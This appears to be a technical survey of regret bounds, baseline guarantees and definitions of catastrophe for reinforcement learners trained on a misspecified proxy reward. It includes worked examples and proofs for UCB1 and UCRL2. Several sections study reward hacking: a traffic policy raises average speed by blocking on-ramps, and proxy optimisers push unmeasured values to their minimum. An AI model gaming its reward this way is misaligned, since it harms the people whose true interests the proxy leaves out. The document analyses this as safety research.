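# Regret bounds and no-worse-than-baseline guarantees when the reward is misspecified

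## What do the two guarantees say?

A regret bound and a baseline guarantee are two kinds of proof about how well a learning system will perform. A regret bound limits how far the system can fall short of the best behaviour available to it. A baseline guarantee uses a less demanding standard, the behaviour already in use. With high probability, the system will do no worse than that behaviour, or worse only by a stated margin. Both belong to reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a system chooses actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward.

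Designers rarely write down a reward that captures everything they care about, so a system that scores well on the written reward can do badly by their standards. How useful a performance guarantee is in that case depends on which reward it uses and what it compares the system with.

### Bandits, decision processes and policies

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) traces the name to a gambler facing several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay differently. An algorithm has K possible actions, called arms, and plays T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and observes a reward from that arm's distribution, which is fixed but initially unknown to the algorithm. A news site that chooses a headline for each visitor faces this problem, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The site never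 finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on a different headline, so it has to show some visitors headlines that may turn out to be poor.

In a bandit, an action affects only the immediate reward. In a Markov decision process, it can also affect what happens later, because the current state, or situation, and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state. For instance, a dose of insulin changes a patient's blood sugar an hour later, and therefore which doses make sense then. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the ordinary bandit as the special case in which the state never changes.

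A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A hospital's dosing protocol is a policy, and so is a coin flip between two headlines. To compare policies one needs a single number for each, and that number is the return: the average reward that the policy collects. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define the return of a policy π under a reward function R as

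J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states, a₀, a₁, a₂ are the actions, and E is the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count less. In Murphy's example, γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. The factor (1 − γ) in front makes the sum a weighted average, so a policy that earns 1 at every step has a return of 1.

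There is a second way to write the same number, and it is the more useful one when the reward may be wrong. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) of a policy is the share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted as before. The return is then the sum, over all pairs of state and action, of occupancy times reward:

J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a)

The occupancy measure μ(s, a) describes only the policy's behaviour, so replacing the reward function while keeping the policy fixed leaves μ unchanged. An error in the reward for a state-action pair therefore distorts the policy's return in proportion to how often the policy visits that pair. Even a large error has little effect on the return if the policy almost never visits the pairs where it occurs.

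### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward R is the function that expresses what the designer wants. The proxy reward R̃ is the one the system receives and optimises. Any difference between the two is misspecification.

Laidlaw and colleagues study a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time. The proxy is average speed, a sensible choice because higher speeds go with shorter commutes among ordinary drivers. A policy trained hard on average speed raised it by using the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely, while the cars on the ramps stood still and their commutes grew without limit.

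Proxies of this kind are hard to avoid. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains a company's software. Its reward might be the number of passed unit tests (small automatic checks on pieces of a program), the output of a model fitted to human judgements, or a mixture of such signals. None of these is the same as how well the software serves the company.

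### The guarantees as formulas

Let π* be a policy with the highest true return that any available policy can reach. That return, J(π*, R), is the optimum. The regret of a policy π is the optimum minus what π obtains, and a regret bound is a proof that

J(π*, R) − J(π, R) ≤ ε

for some stated number ε. This form suits a policy that has finished learning. For a system that learns as it goes, the usual quantity is cumulative regret, which adds up the shortfall over all rounds. If m(a) is the average reward of arm a, and m* is the average reward of the best arm, then the cumulative regret after T rounds is

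Reg(T) = T·m* − [ m(a₁) + m(a₂) + … + m(a_T) ]

where a₁ to a_T are now the arms that the algorithm chose. The name fits, since this is the price of not having known from the start which arm was best. Dividing by T gives the average regret per round, and a good learning algorithm drives that average towards zero as T grows. Proofs of such bounds typically rest on showing that the learner's estimates of the rewards become accurate fast enough.

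A baseline guarantee needs one more ingredient, a baseline policy π_b, which is the existing policy with which the new one is compared. The guarantee is a proof that

J(π, R) ≥ J(π_b, R) − ζ with probability at least 1 − δ

Here ζ is the slack, the loss the user will accept, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. This formula is standard in safe policy improvement, a family of methods that compute a new policy from recorded data. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) credits this approximate version to Laroche and colleagues. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) uses a stricter version with no slack, in which a policy is "safe" if its true performance is no worse than the baseline's. The methods generally get their guarantee by departing from the baseline only where the data support the change.

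The probability 1 − δ accounts for the chance that a small or unrepresentative data set gives a false picture of the transition function, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. This function is the unknown in *More for Less* (2023). Petrik and colleagues state that they take the true reward as known, though they add that estimating it would be a straightforward extension. The data set in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) lists states, actions and next states, but no rewards. More records of that kind would improve the estimate of the transitions but could not reveal a mistake in the reward.

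An algorithm can also have both guarantees. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to find the most profitable version of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of current revenue at any point. Their algorithms keep regret low while keeping the total reward after every round above a fixed fraction of what the default website would have earned. They note that this constraint is equivalent to a limit on "regret to a default strategy", and the title of Petrik and colleagues uses the word in a similar way. This usage can be confusing because regret without such a qualifier means distance from the optimum.

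### A three-action example

A bandit with three actions can illustrate the two guarantees. Actions a and b are ordinary. Action c is an exploit, with a very high proxy reward but a disastrously low true reward.

| Action | True reward R | Proxy reward R̃ | Probability under the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 0.09999 |
| c | −100 | 10 | 0.00001 |

Because there is only one situation, the occupancy measure is just the list of action probabilities. The baseline's true return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.09999 × 2 − 0.00001 × 100, or about 1.099, and its proxy return is about 1.100. The proxy is wrong only about c, where it is off by 110 points, and the baseline plays c once in 100,000 rounds, so the two returns differ by about a thousandth. A designer who checked the proxy against 10,000 recorded actions would have about a 10% chance of seeing c at all.

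Suppose first that the learner uses the true reward. Always playing b achieves the optimum of 2, and the baseline's regret is about 0.901.

A regret bound then implies a baseline guarantee. No policy can beat the optimum, the baseline included, so J(π_b, R) ≤ J(π*, R), and therefore

J(π_b, R) − J(π, R) ≤ J(π*, R) − J(π, R) ≤ ε

A policy with regret at most ε loses at most ε against any baseline, even one that nobody specified. More exactly, the loss is at most ε minus the baseline's own regret, which is 0.901 in the example. If ε is 0.5, the new policy earns at least 1.5, which beats the baseline by at least 0.401. If ε is 5, the policy could earn as little as −3, about 4.1 less than the baseline. A regret bound therefore rules out serious losses against the baseline only when ε is small compared with those losses. With ε = 102, it permits every policy in the example.

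The converse does not hold, because a baseline guarantee with slack ζ limits regret only to ζ plus the gap between the baseline and the optimum. Even with no slack, the new policy may have a regret of 0.901, since keeping the baseline satisfies the guarantee. Petrik and colleagues prove a similar bound for their method. Their policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most the smaller of the baseline's own shortfall and a quantity that depends on the errors in the transition model, and they show that this bound is tight. How useful a baseline guarantee is therefore depends heavily on the baseline, and if the baseline always plays c, every policy satisfies the guarantee.

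The guarantee also allows failures with probability up to δ, and it doesn't limit how bad they can be. For example, if ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a method could return a policy worth 0.999 on 95% of data sets and the policy "always c" on the rest. This method would meet the guarantee, but its average true return would be about −4.05.

### The same example with the proxy

A learner that is given the proxy R̃ instead of R and optimises it perfectly will always play c, the best action under R̃.

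| Policy | True return | True regret | True gain over baseline | Proxy return | Proxy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.099 | 0.901 | 0 | 1.100 | 8.900 |
| Always a | 1 | 1 | −0.099 | 1 | 9 |
| Always b | 2 | 0 | 0.901 | 2 | 8 |
| Always c | −100 | 102 | −101.099 | 10 | 0 |

Under the proxy reward R̃, "always c" satisfies both guarantees. Its regret is 0, and its return exceeds the baseline's by 8.9, so the baseline guarantee holds with zero slack and zero probability of failure. Under the true reward, its regret is 102 and its return is about 101.1 below the baseline's. "Always b", the policy the designer would want, has a proxy regret of 8 and scores almost as badly under the proxy as "always a". The mathematics is correct in both cases, but both formulas depend on a reward function, which here is R̃.

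The traffic simulation in Laidlaw and colleagues shows much the same pattern. The baseline, a model of ordinary human driving, had a true return of about −2,280. A policy trained directly on the true reward reached about −930, which can stand in for the optimum, and a policy trained on the proxy, average speed alone, fell to about −57,380. Optimising the proxy therefore lowered the true return by about 55,100 relative to the baseline, roughly forty times the 1,350 or so that separated the baseline from the best policy found. These are median results over five training runs in a simulator, and the failure, a blocked on-ramp, is not catastrophic.

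An outcome of this kind is a misspecification catastrophe if optimising a proxy causes the true return to fall far below the baseline value, which is the true return the designer would get by deploying no new agent. In the three-action example, the baseline policy continues if nobody deploys anything, so the baseline value is 1.099. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a scale for judging how far below is "far". The policy "always c" qualifies on any reasonable scale, and a learner arrives at it by maximising its proxy reward. Which of the two guarantees, if either, could rule out that policy, and what assumptions about the reward, the baseline and the data would the proof need?

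## Should a catastrophe be measured from the optimum or from the status quo?

Regret measures a bad outcome from the optimum, while the definition of a misspecification catastrophe measures it from the baseline value. An agent can therefore count as harmful under one measure but not the other. The difference between the two is easy to compute in a simple model of an incomplete reward.

### A proxy that leaves something out

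*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the state of the world by L numbers, called attributes, each of which a person would like to be higher. In its example of a system that recommends online content, the attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. A function U gives the true utility of each state and increases with every attribute. It corresponds to the true reward, except that it rates states of the world instead of actions. A second function, C, represents limited resources. It also increases with every attribute, and a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute i also has a minimum value b_i.

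The designer cannot write U down, so the system gets a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so a designer might include revenue and engagement quality and leave out the other two. The system then moves the world from its initial state along any route through the permitted states, as long as the proxy utility approaches the maximum the constraints allow.

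If this process settles, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy utility, so the process could not have finished.

Whether this is bad depends on how low the floors are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem u-costly if pushing the proxy utility to its limit always brings the true utility down to u or below in the long run. Their main result, Theorem 2, concerns the states that are both affordable and worth at least u:

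{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

The theorem's condition is that this set is compact for every u. Loosely, if the state keeps changing in one direction, it must eventually become infeasible or have true utility below u. The condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every attribute k it omits, a low enough floor b_k makes the problem u-costly. Since u can be any number, however negative, there is no limit to how much an incomplete proxy can reduce true utility.

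The proof reuses the exchange of resources. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy utility among the affordable states worth at least u. If the floor b_k is low enough, the omitted attribute k can be lowered slightly from its level in that state, and the freed resources can be spent on an attribute in the proxy. The new state then has a higher proxy utility than any affordable state worth at least u, so a system that drives the proxy utility to its limit must end up among states worth less than u.

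Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* points out two weaknesses in the theorem. First, compactness excludes any true utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can surely do harm even when such a limit exists. Second, the theorem doesn't show that optimisation lowers true utility when the minimum value of each attribute is already fixed. In Neth's example, a person cares about the sum of happiness x and beauty y, both at least 0, subject to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximises happiness alone ends at a true utility of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3), with utility 6, but a small gain for someone who started at (2, 2), with utility 4.

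### Equal regret, opposite results

The recommender system is another example. This simplified calculation is not from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, but it uses their utility function and resource limit. Suppose each of the four attributes has a floor of 0, their squares sum to at most 100, and true utility is their sum. The best state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement quality pushes diversity and well-being to 0 and ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), with a utility of 14.14. Its regret is 5.86 wherever it started.

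| Starting state | True utility at the start | True utility after optimisation | Regret | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 | 14.14 | 5.86 | −1.86 |
| (1, 1, 1, 9.85) | 12.85 | 14.14 | 5.86 | +1.29 |

With the same proxy, the system worsened the first platform, which had diverse content and a healthy community, and improved the second, which had a thriving community and little else. Calculating the change from the regret requires knowing how far each platform started from the optimum, which was 4 for the first and 7.15 for the second. The change is that distance minus the regret of 5.86.

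Neth calls the shortfall from the optimum "ideal proxy loss" and the shortfall from the status quo "actual proxy loss". Neth also shows that fully optimising the proxy is certain to cause actual proxy loss if some attribute the proxy omits is above its floor today and every permitted state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The first platform doesn't meet it, since a state with no community well-being and 5.77 of every other attribute is worth 17.3, more than the initial 16. The platform still ends up worse off than at the start because optimising this proxy drives two attributes to the floor.

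### What the proposed remedies guarantee

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell go on to propose remedies, and the standard of success changes from one to the next.

One remedy is a system that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. The designer's proxy is U itself, with those attributes held at their initial levels. The proxy equals true utility in every state the system can now reach, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain over the starting state, though the gain can be zero. On both platforms in the table, freezing diversity and well-being limits the sum of the squares of revenue and engagement quality to 2, and the existing values of (1, 1) are already optimal under that limit. The system does no harm, but the regret stays at 4 and 7.15.

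Another remedy is to have a person check the state of the world at regular intervals and either supply a new proxy or switch the system off. In the worst case, the system could raise a proxy attribute by a tiny amount while lowering an omitted one by an enormous amount, so the best gain anyone can guarantee is 0, by switching the system off at once (Proposition 3).

A stronger guarantee is possible if the system is efficient, meaning that it takes resources from an omitted attribute only to spend them on the proxy. The sensitivity of an attribute is the change in true utility per unit of resources spent on it, (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ). By Theorem 3, if the proxy is built from the J attributes that currently have strictly the highest sensitivities, every efficient increase in the proxy also increases true utility, as long as the system stays close enough to the current state. Proposition 4 applies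 this result repeatedly. If the person updates the proxy often enough relative to how fast the system changes the world, true utility keeps rising until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal.

On the first platform, revenue and engagement quality each have a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 0.07 for the other two, so the designer's original proxy was the right one to begin with. If the system raises the first pair evenly and lowers the second pair evenly, true utility rises from 16 to 20 and then, if nobody intervenes, falls to 14.14. The theorem guarantees only the first part of the rise. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, both remedies guarantee a gain over the initial state but not its size.

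Only a combination of the two has a guarantee relative to the optimum. In each round, the proxy covers the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds all other attributes fixed. Proposition 5 shows that this process converges to a best possible state. On the first platform, a trade between revenue and diversity leads to (5, 1, 5, 7), worth 18, and a trade between engagement quality and well-being then leads to (5, 5, 5, 5). The second platform needs three rounds, which reach states worth 16, 18 and 20.

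Neth objects that this procedure requires the designer to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and that a designer who could do so would hardly need a proxy. The objection has force, because the guarantee against the optimum depends on nearly complete knowledge of U.

### Baseline value and orthogonal value

Marklund and colleagues argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a catastrophe should not be measured from the optimum. A policy can fall well short of the optimum and still leave people better off, so large regret does not distinguish a disappointing agent from a catastrophic one.

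They also reject the worst case, the value that a capable and malicious agent would produce. The usual worry about misaligned AI is that an agent pursuing some other goal will do damage as a by-product. They compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, who do terrible harm to the animals in it, but less than people who set out to torture them would.

The worst value is also a poor reference for scaling regret. Some theoretical work divides regret by the gap between the best and worst values. In the earlier three-action bandit, "always c" then scores 102/102 = 1, the worst possible. Adding a fourth action worth −10,000 that nobody plays lowers that score to about 0.01, although the consequences of "always c" are unchanged.

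Marklund and colleagues replace these two reference values with two others. One is the baseline value, V∅, which is the expected true return in a world without the agent, including whatever people go on to do there. They model this world by adding a separate set of transition probabilities to the Markov decision process. The expectation also covers designers' uncertainty about which reward function expresses their preferences, since they may not yet have worked out how to specify them. Because the definition uses an average, a way of designing agents that usually helps but occasionally ruins everything can avoid being classed as catastrophic if its average result is high enough.

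Performance is detrimental when it falls below V∅, but a robot that knocks over a vase meets that condition too. The second reference value, orthogonal value or V⊥, helps measure how bad an outcome is. It is the expected true return of a sequence of states that has no statistical connection to the true reward and follows the simplest possible distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe. The actual world has many such connections because people have long been arranging it to their liking and evolution has fitted human needs to it, as with oxygen. Orthogonal value is roughly the value that would remain without them.

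Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ V∅ − η (V∅ − V⊥)

so η is the share of the existing advantage that the agent destroys. The definition makes sense only if V∅ is larger than V⊥. Marklund and colleagues expect this in realistic settings, but they admit contrived exceptions, such as a world in which human activity makes things worse.

They compute both values for a 48-by-48 grid with one state to seek and one to avoid, each placed at random. Reward is highest near the first and lowest near the second. Past human effort has left the world fairly close to the good state, and without an agent it moves a step closer 80% of the time. Baseline value comes to about 7.8, of which 4.1 reflects the favourable starting point and 3.7 the expected progress. Orthogonal value is 0, because a path unrelated to the reward is as likely to pass near the bad state as the good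 one. (These returns omit the factor 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, a baseline value of 7.8 corresponds to 0.78 on the scale of J.)

An agent with a return of 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic here. An agent that kept the world as it found it would have a return of 4.1, which is 0.47-catastrophic, even though it broke nothing. It is debatable whether that should be called catastrophic, and Marklund and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether a human designer would consider any path through this grid a catastrophe.

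They use the building game Minecraft to argue that the drop deserves to be called a catastrophe. A world of a billion cells, each with 440 possible contents, almost certainly contains no city if the contents are random. A Python expression of 12 characters describes that random distribution, and a program that short could hardly describe a city with parks and fine buildings. It could hardly describe the structures the designer most detests either, so orthogonal value lies far above the worst case. This part of the argument is informal, and it depends on using an ordinary programming language, because one could construct a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description.

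An earlier version of the scale used the return of a maximally competent agent whose goal is unrelated to human preferences. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calls this return the "primordial value". Marklund and colleagues dropped it because its validity depends on what such an agent would do in a given environment, which is far from obvious, and a definition of catastrophe shouldn't presuppose the answer.

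### Which status quo?

"No agent deployed" is one of several possible baselines. A similar one, which researchers on side effects have studied in detail, is an agent that is present but does nothing. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the reward at each step, proportional to the current state's distance from a baseline state. They tested three baseline states in small grid worlds.

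The first baseline is the agent's starting state. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a dish travels along a belt towards a hungry customer. The customer eating it is irreversible, so two of the penalties led the agent to take the dish off the belt. An agent without any penalty mostly did not. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) describes the same defect, which is that a starting-state baseline treats all natural change as a side effect.

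The second choice is the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing since the start. This stopped the interference but caused a new problem in another test, where the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have carried it to destruction. Under several penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing. The third choice is the state that would have resulted had the agent skipped only its latest action, and it removed this incentive as well.

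Both failures come from penalising distance from a state. Comparing true returns avoids them, because a rescued vase counts as a gain over the baseline. But one can compute the state-based penalty without knowing the true reward.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where an agent that stops acting causes a crash. Measured from that baseline, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty, and neither does crashing it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) also notes that inaction baselines are not always safe policies. A baseline of "no agent deployed" avoids this problem, because without the agent a human would be driving. Kosoy's proposal, an agent that leaves every decision to a human, is similar.

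Reinforcement learning scores often use random actions as their zero point. In Minecraft, an agent that presses buttons at random would change very little, so its value is close to V∅. In the three-action bandit, random play has a true return of about −32.3. A policy that plays b 80% of the time and c 20% of the time earns −18.4, which is very poor but still well above random play. Marklund and colleagues reject this baseline because its meaning changes with the environment.

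An analyst can instead choose a reference policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues do in their definition of reward hacking. The result depends on that choice, because falling below an excellent reference policy may be harmless, while almost any policy does at least as well as a poor one. Definitions of harm have the same problem. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm relative to a default action or policy, which need not be "do nothing", and leaves the practitioner to select it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) counts an outcome as harm only if it falls below a default utility, and calls the choice of that default "more complicated" than the choice of the utility function.

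A single reference policy also provides no scale for how bad a policy is. In the bandit, "always a" falls short of the baseline by 0.099 and "always c" by 101.099, and a test that checks only whether a policy falls below the baseline treats them alike. Measuring the shortfall distinguishes them, but someone still has to decide how large a shortfall counts as a catastrophe. Orthogonal value is an attempt to set that threshold without an arbitrary number.

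Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, use an absolute threshold. They also write it as η, but theirs is a level of value and not a fraction. A proxy is η-catastrophic in their sense if optimising it ever more powerfully always brings expected human value to η or below. The regret is then at least the highest possible value minus η. (They call this difference the maximum regret, but their definition makes it a minimum.)

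In their railway example, letting two trains run straight on is worth 0.9, needlessly diverting one of them is worth 0.7 or 0.4, and a crash is worth 0. A proxy that leads to the 0.7 diversion is 0.7-catastrophic. If the railway currently runs at 0.4, that diversion counts as a catastrophe even though it is an improvement. The threshold is useful only if someone first sets it sensibly relative to the status quo.

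Cross and colleagues use the threshold to show that a proxy can be catastrophic even if it omits nothing. Their result covers proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but weigh the attributes differently than people do. When the attainable attribute levels are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists if and only if some state worth η or less lies on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling. In the simplified recommender example, (10, 0, 0, 0) is such a state. Optimizing a proxy that covers all four attributes but puts almost all its weight on revenue can therefore lead to a true utility near 10, below both starting points and below the 14.14 that the two-attribute proxy reached.

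Of these baselines, "no agent deployed" is the most defensible for judging catastrophes. It is a fact about the world, so nobody can make an agent look better by choosing a weak comparison. It can still be a low bar when the status quo is bad. On the second platform, the proxy-optimising system passes the test while wiping out a once-thriving community.

### Benefits that never arrive

A standard based on the status quo does not count a missed opportunity as a loss. If an agent could have cured a disease and the designer leaves it switched off, the loss relative to baseline value is zero. Some definitions of catastrophe would include a missed opportunity if it were large and permanent enough. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines existential catastrophe in terms of lost expected value. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves) also considers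 a definition based on the loss of humanity's potential, and suggests that the two are equivalent on the best understanding of "potential".

Using baseline value partly addresses this objection, because it includes the progress people would make on their own. That is why the agent that froze the grid world scored so badly. But baseline value leaves out progress that only the agent could have brought.

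Regret does count those benefits, but when they are large it can obscure a disaster. If the original three-action bandit also had an undiscovered action worth 1,000, the existing policy would have a regret of about 998.9 and "always c" a regret of 1,100. By that measure, keeping the existing policy would be nearly as bad as the disaster, although the difference between them would still be 101.1 points. A regret bound would have to be no larger than about 999.9 to rule out a loss of more than 1 point against the baseline, and nobody could work out that figure without knowing how good the undiscovered action is.

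## What does a regret bound promise, and how is it proved?

A regret bound can rule out a serious loss only if the bound is small compared with that loss, so we need to know how small learning algorithms can make their regret and how long that takes. Cumulative regret never goes down, so a useful bound limits how fast it grows.

A learner that falls short by 0.1 every round has a regret of 0.1T after T rounds, so its average shortfall stays at 0.1. If regret is at most √T, the average shortfall is at most √T/T = 1/√T, which is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.001 after a million. A bound is sublinear if its ratio to T goes to zero as T grows, which means the average shortfall goes to zero too. Some sensible rules have no sublinear bound. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, point out that a learner that picks a random arm with a fixed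 probability, and otherwise the arm with the best record, has linear regret because its random choices keep losing reward at the same rate.

### The proof for UCB1

The same paper introduced UCB1, whose name refers to an upper confidence bound. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. UCB1 plays each arm once, and from then on it computes an index for every arm in each round t:

index = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / s)

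Here s is the number of times UCB1 has played that arm. It then plays the arm with the highest index. The second term is large for arms with few plays, so UCB1 rates each arm about as highly as the data plausibly allow. Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the chosen arm's mean reward is as high as its index, playing it adds no regret. If the mean is lower, the new data lower the index.

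The proof starts by rewriting the regret. Let Δ(a) = m* − m(a) be the gap between the best arm's average reward and that of arm a, and let N(a) be the number of times the learner plays a. Then

Reg(T) = Σ Δ(a) · N(a)

and it is enough to limit how often UCB1 plays each worse arm.

**Confidence interval.** By the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, the average of s independent rewards exceeds its true mean by w or more with probability at most e^(−2sw²). The same bound applies to falling short by w or more. The second term of the index is w = √(2 ln t / s), which makes the bound t⁻⁴, or one in 100 million at round 100.

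**Optimism.** Suppose UCB1 plays a worse arm a in round t when the averages of a and of the best arm are both within their intervals. The best arm's index is then at least m*, and the index of a is at most m(a) + 2w. UCB1 plays the arm with the highest index, so m(a) + 2w ≥ m*, which means 2w ≥ Δ(a).

Substituting the formula for w into 2w ≥ Δ(a) gives s ≤ 8 ln t / Δ(a)². Once UCB1 has played arm a more often than that, it can choose the arm again only if one of the two averages lies outside its interval. In round t there are at most t² combinations of play counts for the two arms, each with a failure probability of at most 2t⁻⁴, so the total failure probability is at most 2/t². Summing this over all rounds gives π²/3, so misleading averages cause at most about 3.3 extra plays in expectation, however long the game lasts.

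The expected number of plays of a worse arm is therefore at most 8 ln T / Δ(a)² + 1 + π²/3. Multiplying by the gap and adding up the worse arms gives the theorem:

E[Reg(T)] ≤ Σ [ 8 ln T / Δ(a) + (1 + π²/3) · Δ(a) ]

Auer and colleagues ran experiments on several bandits, including two with two arms each. In one, the arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 (a gap of 0.3). In the other, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45 (a gap of 0.1). The formula gives the following bounds for these two bandits.

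| Rounds T | Bound, gap 0.3 | Per round | Bound, gap 0.1 | Regret of always playing the worse arm, gap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 185 | 0.185 | 553 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 247 | 0.025 | 737 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 308 | 0.003 | 921 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 370 | 0.0004 | 1,106 | 100,000 |

With the larger gap, UCB1 plays the worse arm at most 1,028 times on average in 100,000 rounds. With the smaller gap, the bound is useless until about round 7,100, because a learner that always played the worse arm would satisfy it.

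Logarithmic growth is the best possible. Lai and Robbins published the argument in 1985, and *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) reproduces it. A learner that does well on every bandit must also do well on one where the apparently worse arm is actually the best, so it has to sample that arm often enough to tell the two cases apart. For reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the long-run formula gives about 37 plays of the worse arm in 100,000 rounds. The UCB1 guarantee is about 28 times larger, and a refined algorithm, KL-UCB, removes most of that difference.

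### The worst case over all bandits

The bound 8 ln T / Δ grows without limit as the gap Δ shrinks. With two arms, regret over T rounds is also at most ΔT, because each pull of the worse arm loses Δ on average. The smaller of these two bounds is largest when they are equal, at Δ = √(8 ln T / T). For 100,000 rounds, that is a gap of about 0.03 and a regret bound of about 3,035, about ten times the bound for a gap of 0.3.

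For K arms, *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) cites a regret bound of 8√(KT ln T) + 3K for a UCB algorithm, whatever the gaps are. No learner can do much better, because *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) shows that every learner has regret of at least order √(KT) on some bandit. An algorithm called MOSS attains this rate, so √(KT) is the best possible worst-case rate up to a constant factor.

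*UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) explains why the logarithmic and square-root rates are both correct. For a fixed bandit, regret grows logarithmically with T. The square-root rate describes the worst case over all bandits for a given T, and there is always a bandit whose gap is just too small to detect in T rounds.

### UCRL2 and the diameter

In a Markov decision process, a bad action can also move the learner to a worse state. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) extends the optimistic approach to this setting with an algorithm called UCRL2. The process has S states, A actions and undiscounted rewards between 0 and 1. Regret after T steps is Tρ* minus the total reward collected, where ρ* is the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy achieves.

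UCRL2 keeps the set of decision processes statistically compatible with its data. It picks the process in that set with the highest achievable average reward and follows a policy that is nearly optimal for it. It recomputes the set and the policy whenever the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled.

The cost of a mistake now depends on how long it takes to recover. For any two states, consider the policy that gets from the first to the second fastest on average. The diameter D is the longest of these average travel times. With probability at least 1 − δ,

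Reg(T) ≤ 34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ))

The proof uses D to bound how much more valuable one state can be than another. A learner in the worst state can reach the best one in D steps on average and loses at most 1 in reward per step on the way, so the two states differ in value by at most D. An error in the estimated transition probabilities therefore adds at most about D times its size to the regret at each step. After N visits to a state-action pair, the error is of order √(S/N), and summing the added regret over T steps and SA pairs gives D · S · √(AT), apart from the logarithm.

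If the learner can enter a state that it cannot leave, D is infinite and so is the bound. A better proof would not fix this in general, because a learner that doesn't know which action leads to such a state may have to try it to find out. If the state's reward is less than ρ*, the learner loses the difference on every later step, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

The bound can be very weak even when the diameter is finite. With 10 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.05, it exceeds T, the largest possible regret, for the first 1.1 billion steps. Jaksch and colleagues also calculate how many steps suffice for an average regret of at most 0.1, which is about 274 billion in this example. The constants are loose, but tightening them would not remove all of the difficulty. Jaksch and colleagues prove that, for large enough problems, every algorithm has an expected regret of at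 least 0.015√(DSAT) on some decision process.

### Better rates since 2024

Most progress on processes that never restart has come from replacing the diameter D with the bias span, the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states. The span is never larger than D and can be much smaller. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) gave the first computationally tractable algorithm that reaches the optimal rate, √(span · SAT) up to logarithms, without knowing the span beforehand.

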